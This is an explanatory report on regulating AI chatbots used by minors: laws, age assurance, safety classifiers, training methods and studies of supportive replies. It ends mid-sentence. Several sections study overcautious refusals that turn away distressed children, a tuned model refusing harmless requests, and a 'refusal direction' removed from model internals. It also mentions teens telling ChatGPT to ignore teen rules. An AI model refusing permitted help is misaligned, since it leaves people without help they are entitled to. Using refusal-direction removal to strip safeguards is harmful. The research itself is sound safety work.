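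In China, an operator that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Other Chinese laws may impose their own penalties. These fines are small, and a large company has more to lose if the authorities order it to stop providing the service. Operators must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must verify the assessment before listing the app.

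### United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates search engines and "user-to-user" services, where people can see what others post. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) explains that the act does not apply to a chatbot that meets three conditions:

- users can interact only with the chatbot, not with each other
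- it does not search multiple websites or databases to produce its answers
- it does not generate pornographic content

The gap drew wide attention in early 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, could investigate the social network X over the images. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

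How much the act requires of the remaining chatbots is disputed. In July 2026 the government said that the act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most, so they must deal with content that is illegal or harmful to children. The legal scholar Rei-Anderson (2026) argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that the duties barely apply to what a chatbot writes, even if the chatbot itself is within the act's scope. On a user-to-user service the duties cover content that another user may encounter, and on a search service they cover what appears in search results. A chatbot's reply to one child in a private chat fits neither description well. Ofcom took a broader view in 2024, at least of chatbots that users create and share, such as those on Character.AI.

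Two acts that became law on 29 April 2026 gave ministers ways to close these gaps. The Crime and Policing Act lets them extend the Online Safety Act's duties to AI services, but only to deal with illegal content and the use of AI to commit certain crimes. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets them require online services to restrict children's access to a whole service or to particular features.

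While the bills were still in Parliament, Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, objected that a power limited to illegal activity would not address chatbots' addictiveness or their effects on mental health. She called the likely result "a partial solution" (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). Her criticism is fair for the Crime and Policing Act, but the children's act partly answers it because ministers can restrict lawful features under it. Critics also objected that Parliament can accept or reject the resulting regulations but not amend them.

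The UK government has announced several rules for chatbots but has not made them law. In June 2026 it said that "romantic companion" chatbots would need a minimum age of 18 and that other chatbots would have to restrict similar features for minors (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). In July it added mandatory breaks for under-18s (DSIT, *Growing up in the online world*, 2026), but it has not decided how long or how frequent they should be. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt. In the public consultation on the plans, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. The government still chose breaks over a ban on simulated friendship, partly because a human persona can be useful, for example for practising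 a foreign language.

On 8 December 2026, ministers put regulations before Parliament that raise the minimum age for social media accounts to 16, starting on 26 May 2027. Those regulations are not aimed at chatbots, but on the same day the government opened a consultation, which closes on 26 January 2027, on extending the illegal-content duties to standalone chatbots. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation is about how to close this gap, not whether to close it. Companies that break the duties could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

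The rules on sexualised chatbots will come separately. Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy told Parliament that the government would regulate in May to restrict these features for children (*Lisa Nandy's statement on social media regulations*, 2026). *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (Smalley, 2026) described this as a ban, beginning in May, on minors using romantic companion chatbots. Nandy's wording is less definite, and regulations that ministers introduce in May could take effect later.

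### European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems in any kind of product. Two clauses of Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, matter most for chatbots. One covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can break it unintentionally. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

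The clause on age could apply to a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely 13-year-old online by pretending to feel abandoned. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gave a similar example, an AI toy that urges children to attempt increasingly risky challenges. But regulators would have to show that the chatbot distorted the child's behaviour and that significant harm was likely, and the evidence that chatbots cause harm is still limited. A sexual conversation that did not change what the child did afterwards might not meet the test. A separate article requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

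The Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It defines a platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public. The Act is therefore much easier to apply to a chatbot built into a social network than to a standalone one, which leaves a gap like the UK's. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on minors advise platforms not to switch on built-in chatbots automatically or nudge children to use them. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the Act.

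The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is expected to address addictive design and manipulative interfaces. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to approve it, so the act places no duties on chatbot operators as of December 2026. In November 2025 the Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents consent, in a non-binding resolution.

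### Barring outputs, barring products and restricting access by age

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot to play her boyfriend. From July 2027, a California operator will have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in her. China already bars operators from offering her a virtual partner. The content categories in Australia's codes would allow the role-play until it became sexually explicit. The operator would then have to check her age or block the material. Under the UK's plans, she could not use an app designed for romantic companionship, but she could still use a general chatbot without its sexual features.

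California's approach of barring certain outputs lets children keep using chatbots for other things. But it depends on imperfect filters, and a regulator can't easily check how well those filters work in private conversations.

A ban on a kind of product is easier to enforce than a requirement to filter replies, because an inspector can check how an app advertises itself and which characters it offers without reading a child's messages. But a general-purpose chatbot can act as a virtual boyfriend whenever a user asks it to. On Character.AI, users also create the characters, so the operator would have to screen each one. The UK plans to address this by restricting features in other chatbots, but those restrictions would again require filtering replies.

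Age restrictions let adults who prove their age keep access to legal material. They also depend heavily on the age check, because an operator that relies on it alone may have no filter for a child who passes as an adult. In a 2026 survey by the charity Internet Matters, which the UK government cites, 32% of children admitted bypassing an age check. The most common method was entering a false birth date, which is why Australia's regulator no longer accepts a user's self-declared age as sufficient.

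## Deciding which users are minors

Operators use age assurance to decide which users get the stricter filter, so even an excellent filter does not protect a child whom they mistake for an adult.

### How a chatbot learns a user's age

The cheapest method is to ask users for their birth date. Some children lie, but asking identifies those who answer honestly and intrudes little on users' privacy, so operators keep it as a first step even where regulators no longer accept it alone.

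The operator can also get an age from the user's device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, requires whoever controls an app to request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when the user downloads and launches the app, according to the official digest that CalMatters reproduces. If a parent enters a child's true age when setting up a phone, every app on it could then receive the child's age bracket. However, the signal describes the person registered on the device, so a nine-year-old using her father's tablet will look like an adult.

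Identity documents are stronger evidence of age. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the birth date and compares the photo with a live selfie. The comparison makes it harder to borrow a parent's document. A face check needs only the selfie, from which a model estimates the user's age. The estimate is least reliable close to the legal limit, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look much the same. *Verifying Age*, a help page from Persona, a company that runs such checks, also describes searching credit bureau and public records. It recommends layering the methods, starting with the email address or phone number given at sign-up.

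Finally, a classifier can predict age from how someone uses the chatbot. Users don't have to do anything, and the classifier can catch a child who lied about a birth date. But a new account provides little history to base a prediction on.

### What OpenAI, Character.AI and Anthropic do

OpenAI uses both the age users give and a model that predicts whether they are under 18. The model bases its prediction on how long an account has existed, when the user is active and how usage changes over time, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). A more recent help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. Users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom the model classifies as under 18, automatically get the restricted version OpenAI launched in August, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when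 it is unsure. Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age through Persona with a selfie or an identity document.

The help page says prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. In early 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's summary. The summary also said ChatGPT had about 100 million under-18 users a week, so a 12% error rate would leave about 12 million of them with adult settings. OpenAI may have improved the system since. At the time, it was planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, which would have made these errors more serious. Its wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed the launch indefinitely.

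An outside test in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, had less encouraging results. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The system may do better with real children because test accounts lack months of a real teenager's habits, but a user can hardly give a clearer signal than saying they are 13.

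The system also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode. Even a low error rate would affect many people, because OpenAI claims over a billion weekly users and most are adults. If there were 900 million adults and the system misjudged 5% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would put 45 million adults in teen mode alongside the 88 million minors it recognised. About one in three users in teen mode would then be an adult.

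Adults wrongly treated as minors have a reason to get the mistake corrected, but a teenager who gains adult access has little reason to report it. If ChatGPT notifies a parent that a linked account is about to lose its teen protections and this is a mistake, the parent can't correct it, because only the teenager can verify their age, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

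Character.AI took a more drastic approach, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose its main feature, open-ended chat with its characters, by 25 November (Nolan, 2025). The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users. Minors could still generate images and read their old chats. The company said regulators and others had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which implies that better filtering might not have been enough.

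During the transition, Character.AI judged users' ages by the type of character they chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This is a weak signal because many adults like stories set in high schools. The company also introduced selfie checks through Persona, which asked for an identity document only if the selfie failed. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology site, reported that some adults flagged as minors could not submit a document and had to contact customer support.

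Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use Claude, its consumer chatbot. Users confirm that they are 18 or over when they sign up, and the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. Users can recover a disabled account by verifying their age through another company, Yoti, with a selfie, an identity document or Yoti's app. A minor Anthropic doesn't detect therefore uses a product meant for adults.

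### How age errors weaken the filter

Suppose an operator recognises 90% of minors, and its filter for minors has a recall of 95%, meaning it catches 95% of prohibited replies. If the chatbot generates 1,000 prohibited replies for minors, 900 are for minors the operator has recognised, and the filter stops 855 of those. The whole system therefore catches 85.5%.

In this example, 145 replies get through. The filter misses 45 of them, and the other 100, more than two thirds, go to children the age check failed to identify, so the filter never ran. A perfect filter would raise the number of blocked replies from 855 to 900, while perfect age recognition would raise it to 950.

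This calculation ignores the adult filter, which may stop some of the same replies. A fuller version is:

share caught = *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

Here *r* is the share of prohibited replies generated for recognised minors, *m* is the share of those that the minor filter catches, and *a* is the share of those generated for unrecognised minors that the adult filter catches. If the adult filter catches 60%, the total rises to 91.5%. *a* depends heavily on the subject. An operator may block encouragement of suicide almost as strictly for adults as for children, but allow adults unlimited romantic role-play. Mistaking a minor for an adult then weakens the rules on romance much more than those on suicide.

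The calculation also assumes that age errors are independent of what children ask for, so that the 10% of minors whom the system misses receive 10% of the prohibited replies. They could easily receive more, because some children claim to be adults to get what the teen version withholds. If the missed minors account for 30% of prohibited replies, *r* falls to 70% and the minor filter catches only 66.5% of the total, even though the system still recognises 90% of minors.

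The dependence can also raise the share of prohibited replies that the filter catches. If the system mostly misses children who have just joined and rarely use the chatbot, the missed children might receive only 2% of prohibited replies, and the filter would catch 93.1% of the total. For ChatGPT, the Youth AI Safety Institute's test suggests the worse case, because the system failed on accounts whose users had claimed to be adults.

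### What California and Colorado require

California's SB 1119 lets operators either determine which users are children or apply the child protections to everyone. With the second option, the filter in the example runs for every minor and catches 95% of prohibited replies, and nobody has to prove their age, but adults lose access to whatever the rules withhold from children. The operator of a homework helper could easily accept that. A companion app that sells virtual romance to adults would lose its main product, so its operator has a strong incentive to check ages instead.

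Colorado's chatbot law, HB 26-1263, requires operators to estimate age by "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods. Rule 9 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft due to take effect on 1 January 2027, explains what those terms mean. An operator could not rely only on a user's stated age, or accept only a government identity document as proof of age. It would have to use signals from the device or app store, but could not wilfully disregard reliable evidence that contradicted them. It would also have to update its estimate as new evidence arrived, including from conversations.

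The draft also says that an inconclusive check "cannot provide the basis" for deciding that a user is not a minor. If a face check estimates that a user is 19, but the method is often wrong by three years, the operator could not treat that result as proof of adulthood. It would need better evidence or have to keep the child protections on. Adults with inconclusive results may therefore be treated as minors, but they can usually resolve this by taking another check.

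Ignoring a user's direct statement that they are a minor, ignoring repeated talk of school grades, or automatically filling in an adult birth date on the sign-up form would count against an operator accused of wilfully disregarding clear evidence of age. If a chatbot acknowledged that a user was 13 and kept the adult settings on, its operator would have to justify that under this rule.

Rule 9 sets a looser standard for accuracy. It requires operators to test their methods and show accuracy "in line with industry standard rates", but it doesn't specify a rate. If every large operator missed 12% of minors, a method that missed 12% might comply.

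### The privacy objection

An operator has to check every user to find the minors, so adults may have to show their faces or documents to use a legal product. Several adults in TechRadar's report objected to this. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification is an ineffective idea carried over from social media laws, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls also require the operator to know which account belongs to the child.

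Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to personal data that a chatbot company holds. Jones (2026) objected in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the company was offering users' private conversations for sale or licence along with its models. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened in the case. On 2 December the company announced a buyer for its platform and said this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". User information would move with the platform so people could keep their accounts and chat histories.

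Character.ai's sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. The exclusion depends on the company's age labels, so if the company mistook a 15-year-old for an adult, her conversations would go to the buyer. A more accurate age check would have protected her privacy in that case.

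Defenders of age assurance can also point out that a check need not reveal much. An age bracket from the phone is enough to tell an operator which rules to apply. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail from Yoti, which deletes the selfie or document right after the check. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction but never sees the image, which Persona deletes within seven days. Discord, a messaging platform that faces the same objection, says in its *Age Assurance Update FAQ* that its partners must estimate age from faces entirely on the user's device. Colorado's draft would bar operators from using age-check data for any other purpose, except as the law requires.

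The draft also accepts *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic technique that lets someone prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. An organisation that has already verified a user's age issues a digital credential, and the user's phone produces a proof that the holder is over 18. The chatbot can check the proof without learning the holder's name or birth date. However, a child who borrows an adult's unlocked phone might be able to use the adult's credential.

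None of these techniques solves the privacy problem with prediction, which is that it analyses what people do and, in ChatGPT's case, the topics they discuss. Colorado's draft would require operators to consider what conversations reveal about age, but also to collect only the data they need. OpenAI lets users opt out of prediction by verifying their age with Persona, if verification is available for their account. People who cannot take a selfie are allowed to verify with a document alone, but users who simply don't want to share their face may not be able to.

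## How a chatbot detects prohibited content and what it says instead

Once an operator decides that a user is probably a minor, its chatbot has to recognise prohibited exchanges and replace the prohibited reply with a better one. Both tasks depend on a written policy, because a classifier can't apply a phrase such as "encouraging self-harm" until someone has defined it.

### From a legal phrase to a label

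OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write a policy for this free classifier, which reads the policy in ordinary language along with the text in question and reasons about whether the text breaks it. Most older classifiers learn fixed categories from labelled examples, so an operator has to retrain them when the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator edits the policy instead.

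OpenAI recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions on what to output, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and short examples of each. For California's ban on encouraging self-harm, the definitions would have to specify whether "encouraging" includes agreeing with a child who says there is no point in going on. The criteria might list praise for self-injury as a violation and facts about treatment as acceptable. OpenAI advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which make it unclear when a rule applies.

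The guide's sample policy is about spam. It sorts texts into severity levels, and the most severe level also triggers an escalation. Each text gets two labels, one for what it contains and one for what the user is asking for. A self-harm policy built the same way might work like this:

| Exchange | What it contains | What the user asks for | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child asks how therapists treat self-harm | Nothing harmful | Nothing harmful | Answer |
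| A child says she has hurt herself | Self-harm, serious | Nothing harmful | Supportive reply with a crisis referral |
| A child asks for a method | Little or nothing | Self-harm, most serious | Withhold the method, respond to the child's distress, refer |
| The chatbot's draft reply praises self-injury | Self-harm, most serious | Not applicable | Block and replace |

Some rules in the sample spam policy would be dangerous if applied to suicide. For example, when a case is unclear, the policy lowers the severity by one level and seeks clarification. An operator would probably want to keep the higher level while asking, because an unnecessary expression of concern does much less harm than a missed crisis.

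OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) and that putting more policies in the same prompt makes the classifier slightly less accurate. To cover the fourteen outputs in California's law, an operator must either run several checks on each reply, which takes more time and computing power, or accept more mistakes.

In March 2026 OpenAI released six ready-made policies for teenagers, described in its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. None specifically covers suicide, the subject on which the state laws agree most. *Part 1* of a series on child-safety practice describes a separate project by the organisation Vys, with the classifier company Zentropi, to launch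 the first open-source policy on self-harm and suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

OpenAI's announcement gives no accuracy figures for the six policies, but the company's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* includes test examples for each one, so developers can measure whether a change of wording makes the classifier better or worse. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules.

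### Health questions, survivors, fiction and worried friends

California's law allows a chatbot to tell a 14-year-old how anorexia damages the heart, so the chatbot's policy should accept facts about symptoms, risks and treatment, and treat tips on dangerous weight loss as violations. Meta's *Helping Teens See Age-Appropriate Content* has a similar exception for social media posts, allowing some graphic material in medical contexts or when people share it to raise awareness. Some tests of child safety are much stricter. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) criticises one that could count it as inappropriate to ask what happens if someone drinks too much at a party, even though a teenager might have a very good reason to ask.

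A girl describing a sexual assault may use the same words as someone who wants sexual material. Labeling a message's content separately from its request helps tell them apart, because her message contains sexual violence but asks for nothing prohibited. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse supportively. It sometimes made a similar mistake, treating victims and witnesses as people planning a crime and inviting them to reflect on their morals.

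Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not engage in first-person romantic or sexual role-play with a teenager, even if the user presents it as fictional, historical or educational, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. A rule against role-play is easier to apply than one about how romantic a text may be. As reported, OpenAI's rule would not stop a student from discussing *Romeo and Juliet*.

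Requests from a user worried about a friend are harder to answer safely, because the information that helps one person can hurt another. Cha and colleagues showed practitioners a scenario in which a young user wanted to help someone who had overdosed. One practitioner objected to a reply that explained dangerous doses, since a child could use it as instructions. The chatbot could have left out the doses and told the user to call emergency services immediately.

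### Training and run-time instructions

The first layer of protection is the model's own training. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17, as part of the company's written rules for its models. It makes four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
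- treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults
- be clear about what they can expect

The principles call for extra care with self-harm, sexualised role-play, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If a teenager is in imminent danger, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency or crisis services. OpenAI says these rules describe intended behaviour, so they are not evidence of how often the model follows them.

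To turn rules into behaviour, developers reward the model for good replies during training. Older methods mostly taught a model when to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which judges the reply itself. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises, and each reply earns a reward:

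*reward* = *h* × *s*

A reply's reward is *h* × *s*, where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes supporting the user's wellbeing when the chatbot can't do what they asked. A detailed but seriously harmful answer has an *s* of 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a refusal with good advice might score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the model learns to include advice when it refuses.

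When the scores are multiplied, higher helpfulness can also make up for lower safety. A very helpful reply that slightly breaks the policy could score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just above the fully safe reply. To prevent this for minors, an operator would have to give even small violations a very low *s*.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, it produced safer replies when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe replies otherwise. Replies to malicious prompts became more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale, mainly because the model offered warnings and safe alternatives. The detailed results cover illicit activity, erotic content, hate and private information, but not self-harm, and there are no results for minors. They are therefore better evidence for the general approach than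 for its use with a suicidal teenager.

The second layer is a set of instructions, which can differ for minors, that the operator sends to the model along with the conversation. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI's rules rank the company's instructions above those of app developers, and developers' instructions above users'. A teenager who asks ChatGPT to ignore the teen rules should therefore fail, but the model learned this ranking in training and can misapply it.

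### Classifiers and their errors

Operators can add a separate check using one of several kinds of classifier. The simplest ones check which words a text contains. Others compare its meaning with that of labelled examples. Ready-made safety models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, come with their own fixed categories. Gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy, is slower and costs more to run. OpenAI's guide says that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better than gpt-oss-safeguard at the task it was trained for.

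An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, compared three small classifiers at sorting prompts into five areas of risk for teenagers: sexual content, social harm, self-harm and distress, risky or illegal behaviour, and substance use. The one that relied on word frequencies chose the right area 70% of the time, and the two that compared meanings did so 85% of the time. These figures don't measure how well the classifiers detect whether a message is harmful at all, and because they are averages, they don't give the error rate for self-harm alone. The area determines the response, so if a message about self-harm is misclassified as risky or illegal behaviour, the child may get a warning about consequences instead of comfort.

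To save money, OpenAI runs its classifiers in a *cascade*, in which small classifiers with high recall find texts that may be relevant to a priority risk and pass only those to the reasoning classifier. The cascade also reduces false positives, because both stages must flag a text before the filter acts, but a prohibited text gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage has a recall of 99% and the second catches 90% of the prohibited texts it receives, the cascade catches 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%, of all prohibited texts.

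Combining independent layers of protection lets fewer prohibited replies reach the user, because a reply has to get past every layer. For example, if a trained model gives prohibited replies to 2% of the requests designed to elicit them, and the output filter misses 10% of those replies, then 0.2% of the requests result in a prohibited reply reaching the user. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If the same fictional framing gets past both the model's training and the filter, the figure could be close to 2%.

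An operator can have gpt-oss-safeguard check the whole chat when a message's meaning depends on context, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. In another scenario from Cha and colleagues, a young user said they had failed a test and asked a factual question about places in their city that a suicidal person might seek out. On its own, the question could have come from a tourist. Practitioners considered the reply dangerous, even though it could be accurate, polite and free of prohibited words.

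### Choosing a reply

When a filter or the model itself recognises a problem, the operator has six main options. Some of them work well together.

| Response | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Simple, and gives no harmful detail | Can leave a child in distress with nothing |
| Partial answer | Gives safe information and omits the rest | Depends on judging which details are dangerous |
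| Rewritten reply | Can repair a harmful or unhelpful draft | Takes longer and can introduce new errors |
| Crisis referral | Connects the child with trained people | Easy to ignore, especially if it replaces a real response |
| Human review | A person can weigh the context | Usually too slow for a live conversation, and intrusive |
| Notice to a parent | Brings in an adult who can act | Dangerous if the parent is the problem |

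### How a refusal can do harm

Developers have often treated refusal as the safe choice, and many tests of chatbots for children count a refusal as a success. Cha and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, asked 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers and therapists, whether they considered refusal safe.

The researchers chose twelve scenarios based on documented cases of harm to children, on subjects including abuse, eating disorders, bullying and isolation. They sent each to real chatbots and picked two contrasting replies. In interviews in July and August 2025, each practitioner read two or three pairs of replies, explained how they would have answered the child, and judged whether each reply left the child better or worse off.

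Practitioners described refusals as dismissive and potentially harmful. One pointed out that a child who has always heard that nobody will help may finally ask for support, get turned away and conclude that asking is pointless. A refusal could plausibly do this damage and still pass a test that only looks for prohibited content.

They also disliked many of the replies that did engage. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot supplied them without mentioning the age gap. Chatbots also told children to confide in a parent without accounting for the possibility that the parent might be abusing them or using drugs. Some replies were too long for a child to read. Even a correct referral could fail because of the hotline's name, because a teenager who doesn't think of a relationship as abusive is unlikely to call a sexual assault hotline.

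Most practitioners wanted the chatbot to connect children with human help. One summed this up as thanking the child, showing basic empathy, and suggesting a trusted adult and a suitable hotline. Many also wanted it to ask questions before giving advice. One practitioner thought that telling a child to talk to their mother was dangerous, but another endorsed the same suggestion. Several worried that asking for a child's location or age to find local services would teach children to reveal too much. One suggested listing the options for each age group so that the child needn't say how old they are.

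The study collected professional opinions on single invented exchanges and did not follow any children, so it can't show how often refusals put young people off seeking help. Still, these practitioners have seen how children react when adults turn them away, and they object strongly enough that an operator shouldn't count every refusal as a success.

### Rewriting replies with CR4T

An and colleagues at Virginia Tech designed CR4T (Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers) to repair both harmful replies and unnecessary refusals. A classifier first assigns the user's message to one of the five areas of risk. The chatbot drafts a reply, and CR4T checks whether the draft is unsafe or a refusal. If it is neither, the user receives it unchanged. Otherwise, a model rewrites it under rules for that area. For self-harm, the model must remove methods and doses, acknowledge the teenager's distress and encourage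 them to seek support. For sexual content, it must remove explicit description, encourage clear boundaries and, where appropriate, suggest talking to a trusted adult.

The team ran 513 prompts, mostly from two child-safety tests, through four freely available models, producing 2,052 replies. Of these, 262 were unsafe or refusals, and CR4T turned 177 of them (68%) into safe replies that weren't refusals. The rate was 72% for self-harm and mental health, 71% for sexual content and 62% for risky or illegal behaviour. It varied more by model than by subject; it was 96% for replies from Qwen-2.5-7B but only 34% for those from Llama-3.1-8B.

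Rewriting only the problem replies worked better than rewriting every reply. It cut unsafe replies from 1.2% to 0.4% and refusals from about 12% to 4%. When every reply was rewritten, 0.7% were unsafe and 9% were refusals. Llama's refusal rate rose from 17% to 25% when every reply was rewritten, so the extra step sometimes replaced a good answer with a refusal.

The safety gain is smaller than these results suggest, because only 25 of the 262 problem replies were unsafe and the other 237 were refusals. CR4T counts every refusal as a failure, but some were probably correct, since its prompts come largely from tests that include requests a chatbot ought to decline. Llama Guard, which judged safety, was not designed specifically for teenagers. Two other AI models scored the quality of the rewritten replies, with no input from teenagers. They rated the guidance as more constructive, at 4.1 out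 of 5 compared with 3.7 before, but agreed with each other only weakly to moderately.

CR4T needs a complete draft before it can determine whether to rewrite it, so the operator can't display the reply word by word as the model writes it. That delay may be acceptable for the small share of conversations that an earlier classifier has marked as sensitive.

### Supportive refusals with PsychoSafe

PsychoSafe adds psychological support to a chatbot's refusals. Barmina and colleagues based it on brief methods that counsellors and crisis workers use, such as psychological first aid. Each reply contains a clear but kind refusal, a short calming or self-help step, a referral to an outside service, and a supportive closing. The team paired 8,019 harmful prompts with replies of this kind. About a third of the prompts concern suicide and self-harm, and the rest concern substance use, weapons, violence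 and sexual crimes.

They tried two ways of getting the model Qwen 3.5 27B to reply like this: giving it a long set of instructions at run time, and training it further on the example replies. An AI judge scored the results on 500 prompts kept out of the training data.

The instructions raised the overall score from 72 to 92 out of 100. The model already refused 91% of these prompts with a minimal instruction, so most of the gain came from better refusals. The share that referred the user to outside help rose from 65% to 95%, and replies became more relevant to what the user had written. The instructions also made the model too cautious. On XSTest, a separate set of prompts, it refused 24% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 12% under the minimal instruction.

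Further training raised the rates of refusal and referral to almost 100%, but the trained model's replies were less relevant than the original's. The researchers had written only 14 example replies and reused them across thousands of prompts. The trained model gave the template crisis reply even to some factual or harmless questions.

In other tests, the trained model complied with essentially none of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories, but refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, compared with 59% for the original model. Barmina and colleagues think it generalises poorly outside the five subjects in its training, but that doesn't easily explain its SORRY-Bench result. The two tests used different AI judges, and one of them may have misread supportive, indirect refusals. Until someone has checked this, the instructions look like a safer choice than the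 trained model for a general chatbot.

As with CR4T, nobody has tested whether PsychoSafe's replies help real users. Its evaluation used single English messages from general safety datasets, with no focus on minors.

### Recognising suicide risk is not enough

A natural way to connect a classifier to a chatbot is to tell the model what the classifier has found. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that this can make replies worse. The study tested eight models on about 3,200 social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The models received each post alone, with a label describing its content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped write, or with both. An AI judge checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information or agreeing with harmful beliefs.

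Without a label or protocol, most models rarely refused, but their replies often had faults. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the judge found at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model. Adding the label made the models refuse less, but four of the eight gave significantly more faulty replies and none gave significantly fewer. GPT-4o-mini's share of faulty replies rose from 39% to 57%. Some models named irrelevant or unreliable sources of help, or escalated the situation more than they should have.

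The protocol required models to acknowledge the disclosure, check whether the person was safe and help them find support. It reduced faulty replies significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and in all 24 when the models also had the label. With both, at most 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts were faulty. An operator that passes a classifier's warning to a model should therefore also include instructions on how to respond.

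The team also looked inside the models for the cause of the refusals. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful requests, none of them about suicide or self-harm, and subtracted the average for harmless requests. The result is a *refusal direction*, a pattern that tends to be stronger when a model is about to refuse.

This pattern also predicted which disclosures of suicidal thoughts the models would refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern was stronger for a refused post than for an answered one about nine times out of ten. Some models may therefore turn away a suicidal person through the same mechanism they use to reject a criminal request.

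To test for cause and effect, the researchers removed the pattern from two models as they wrote their replies. If **h** is the model's internal state and **d** is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

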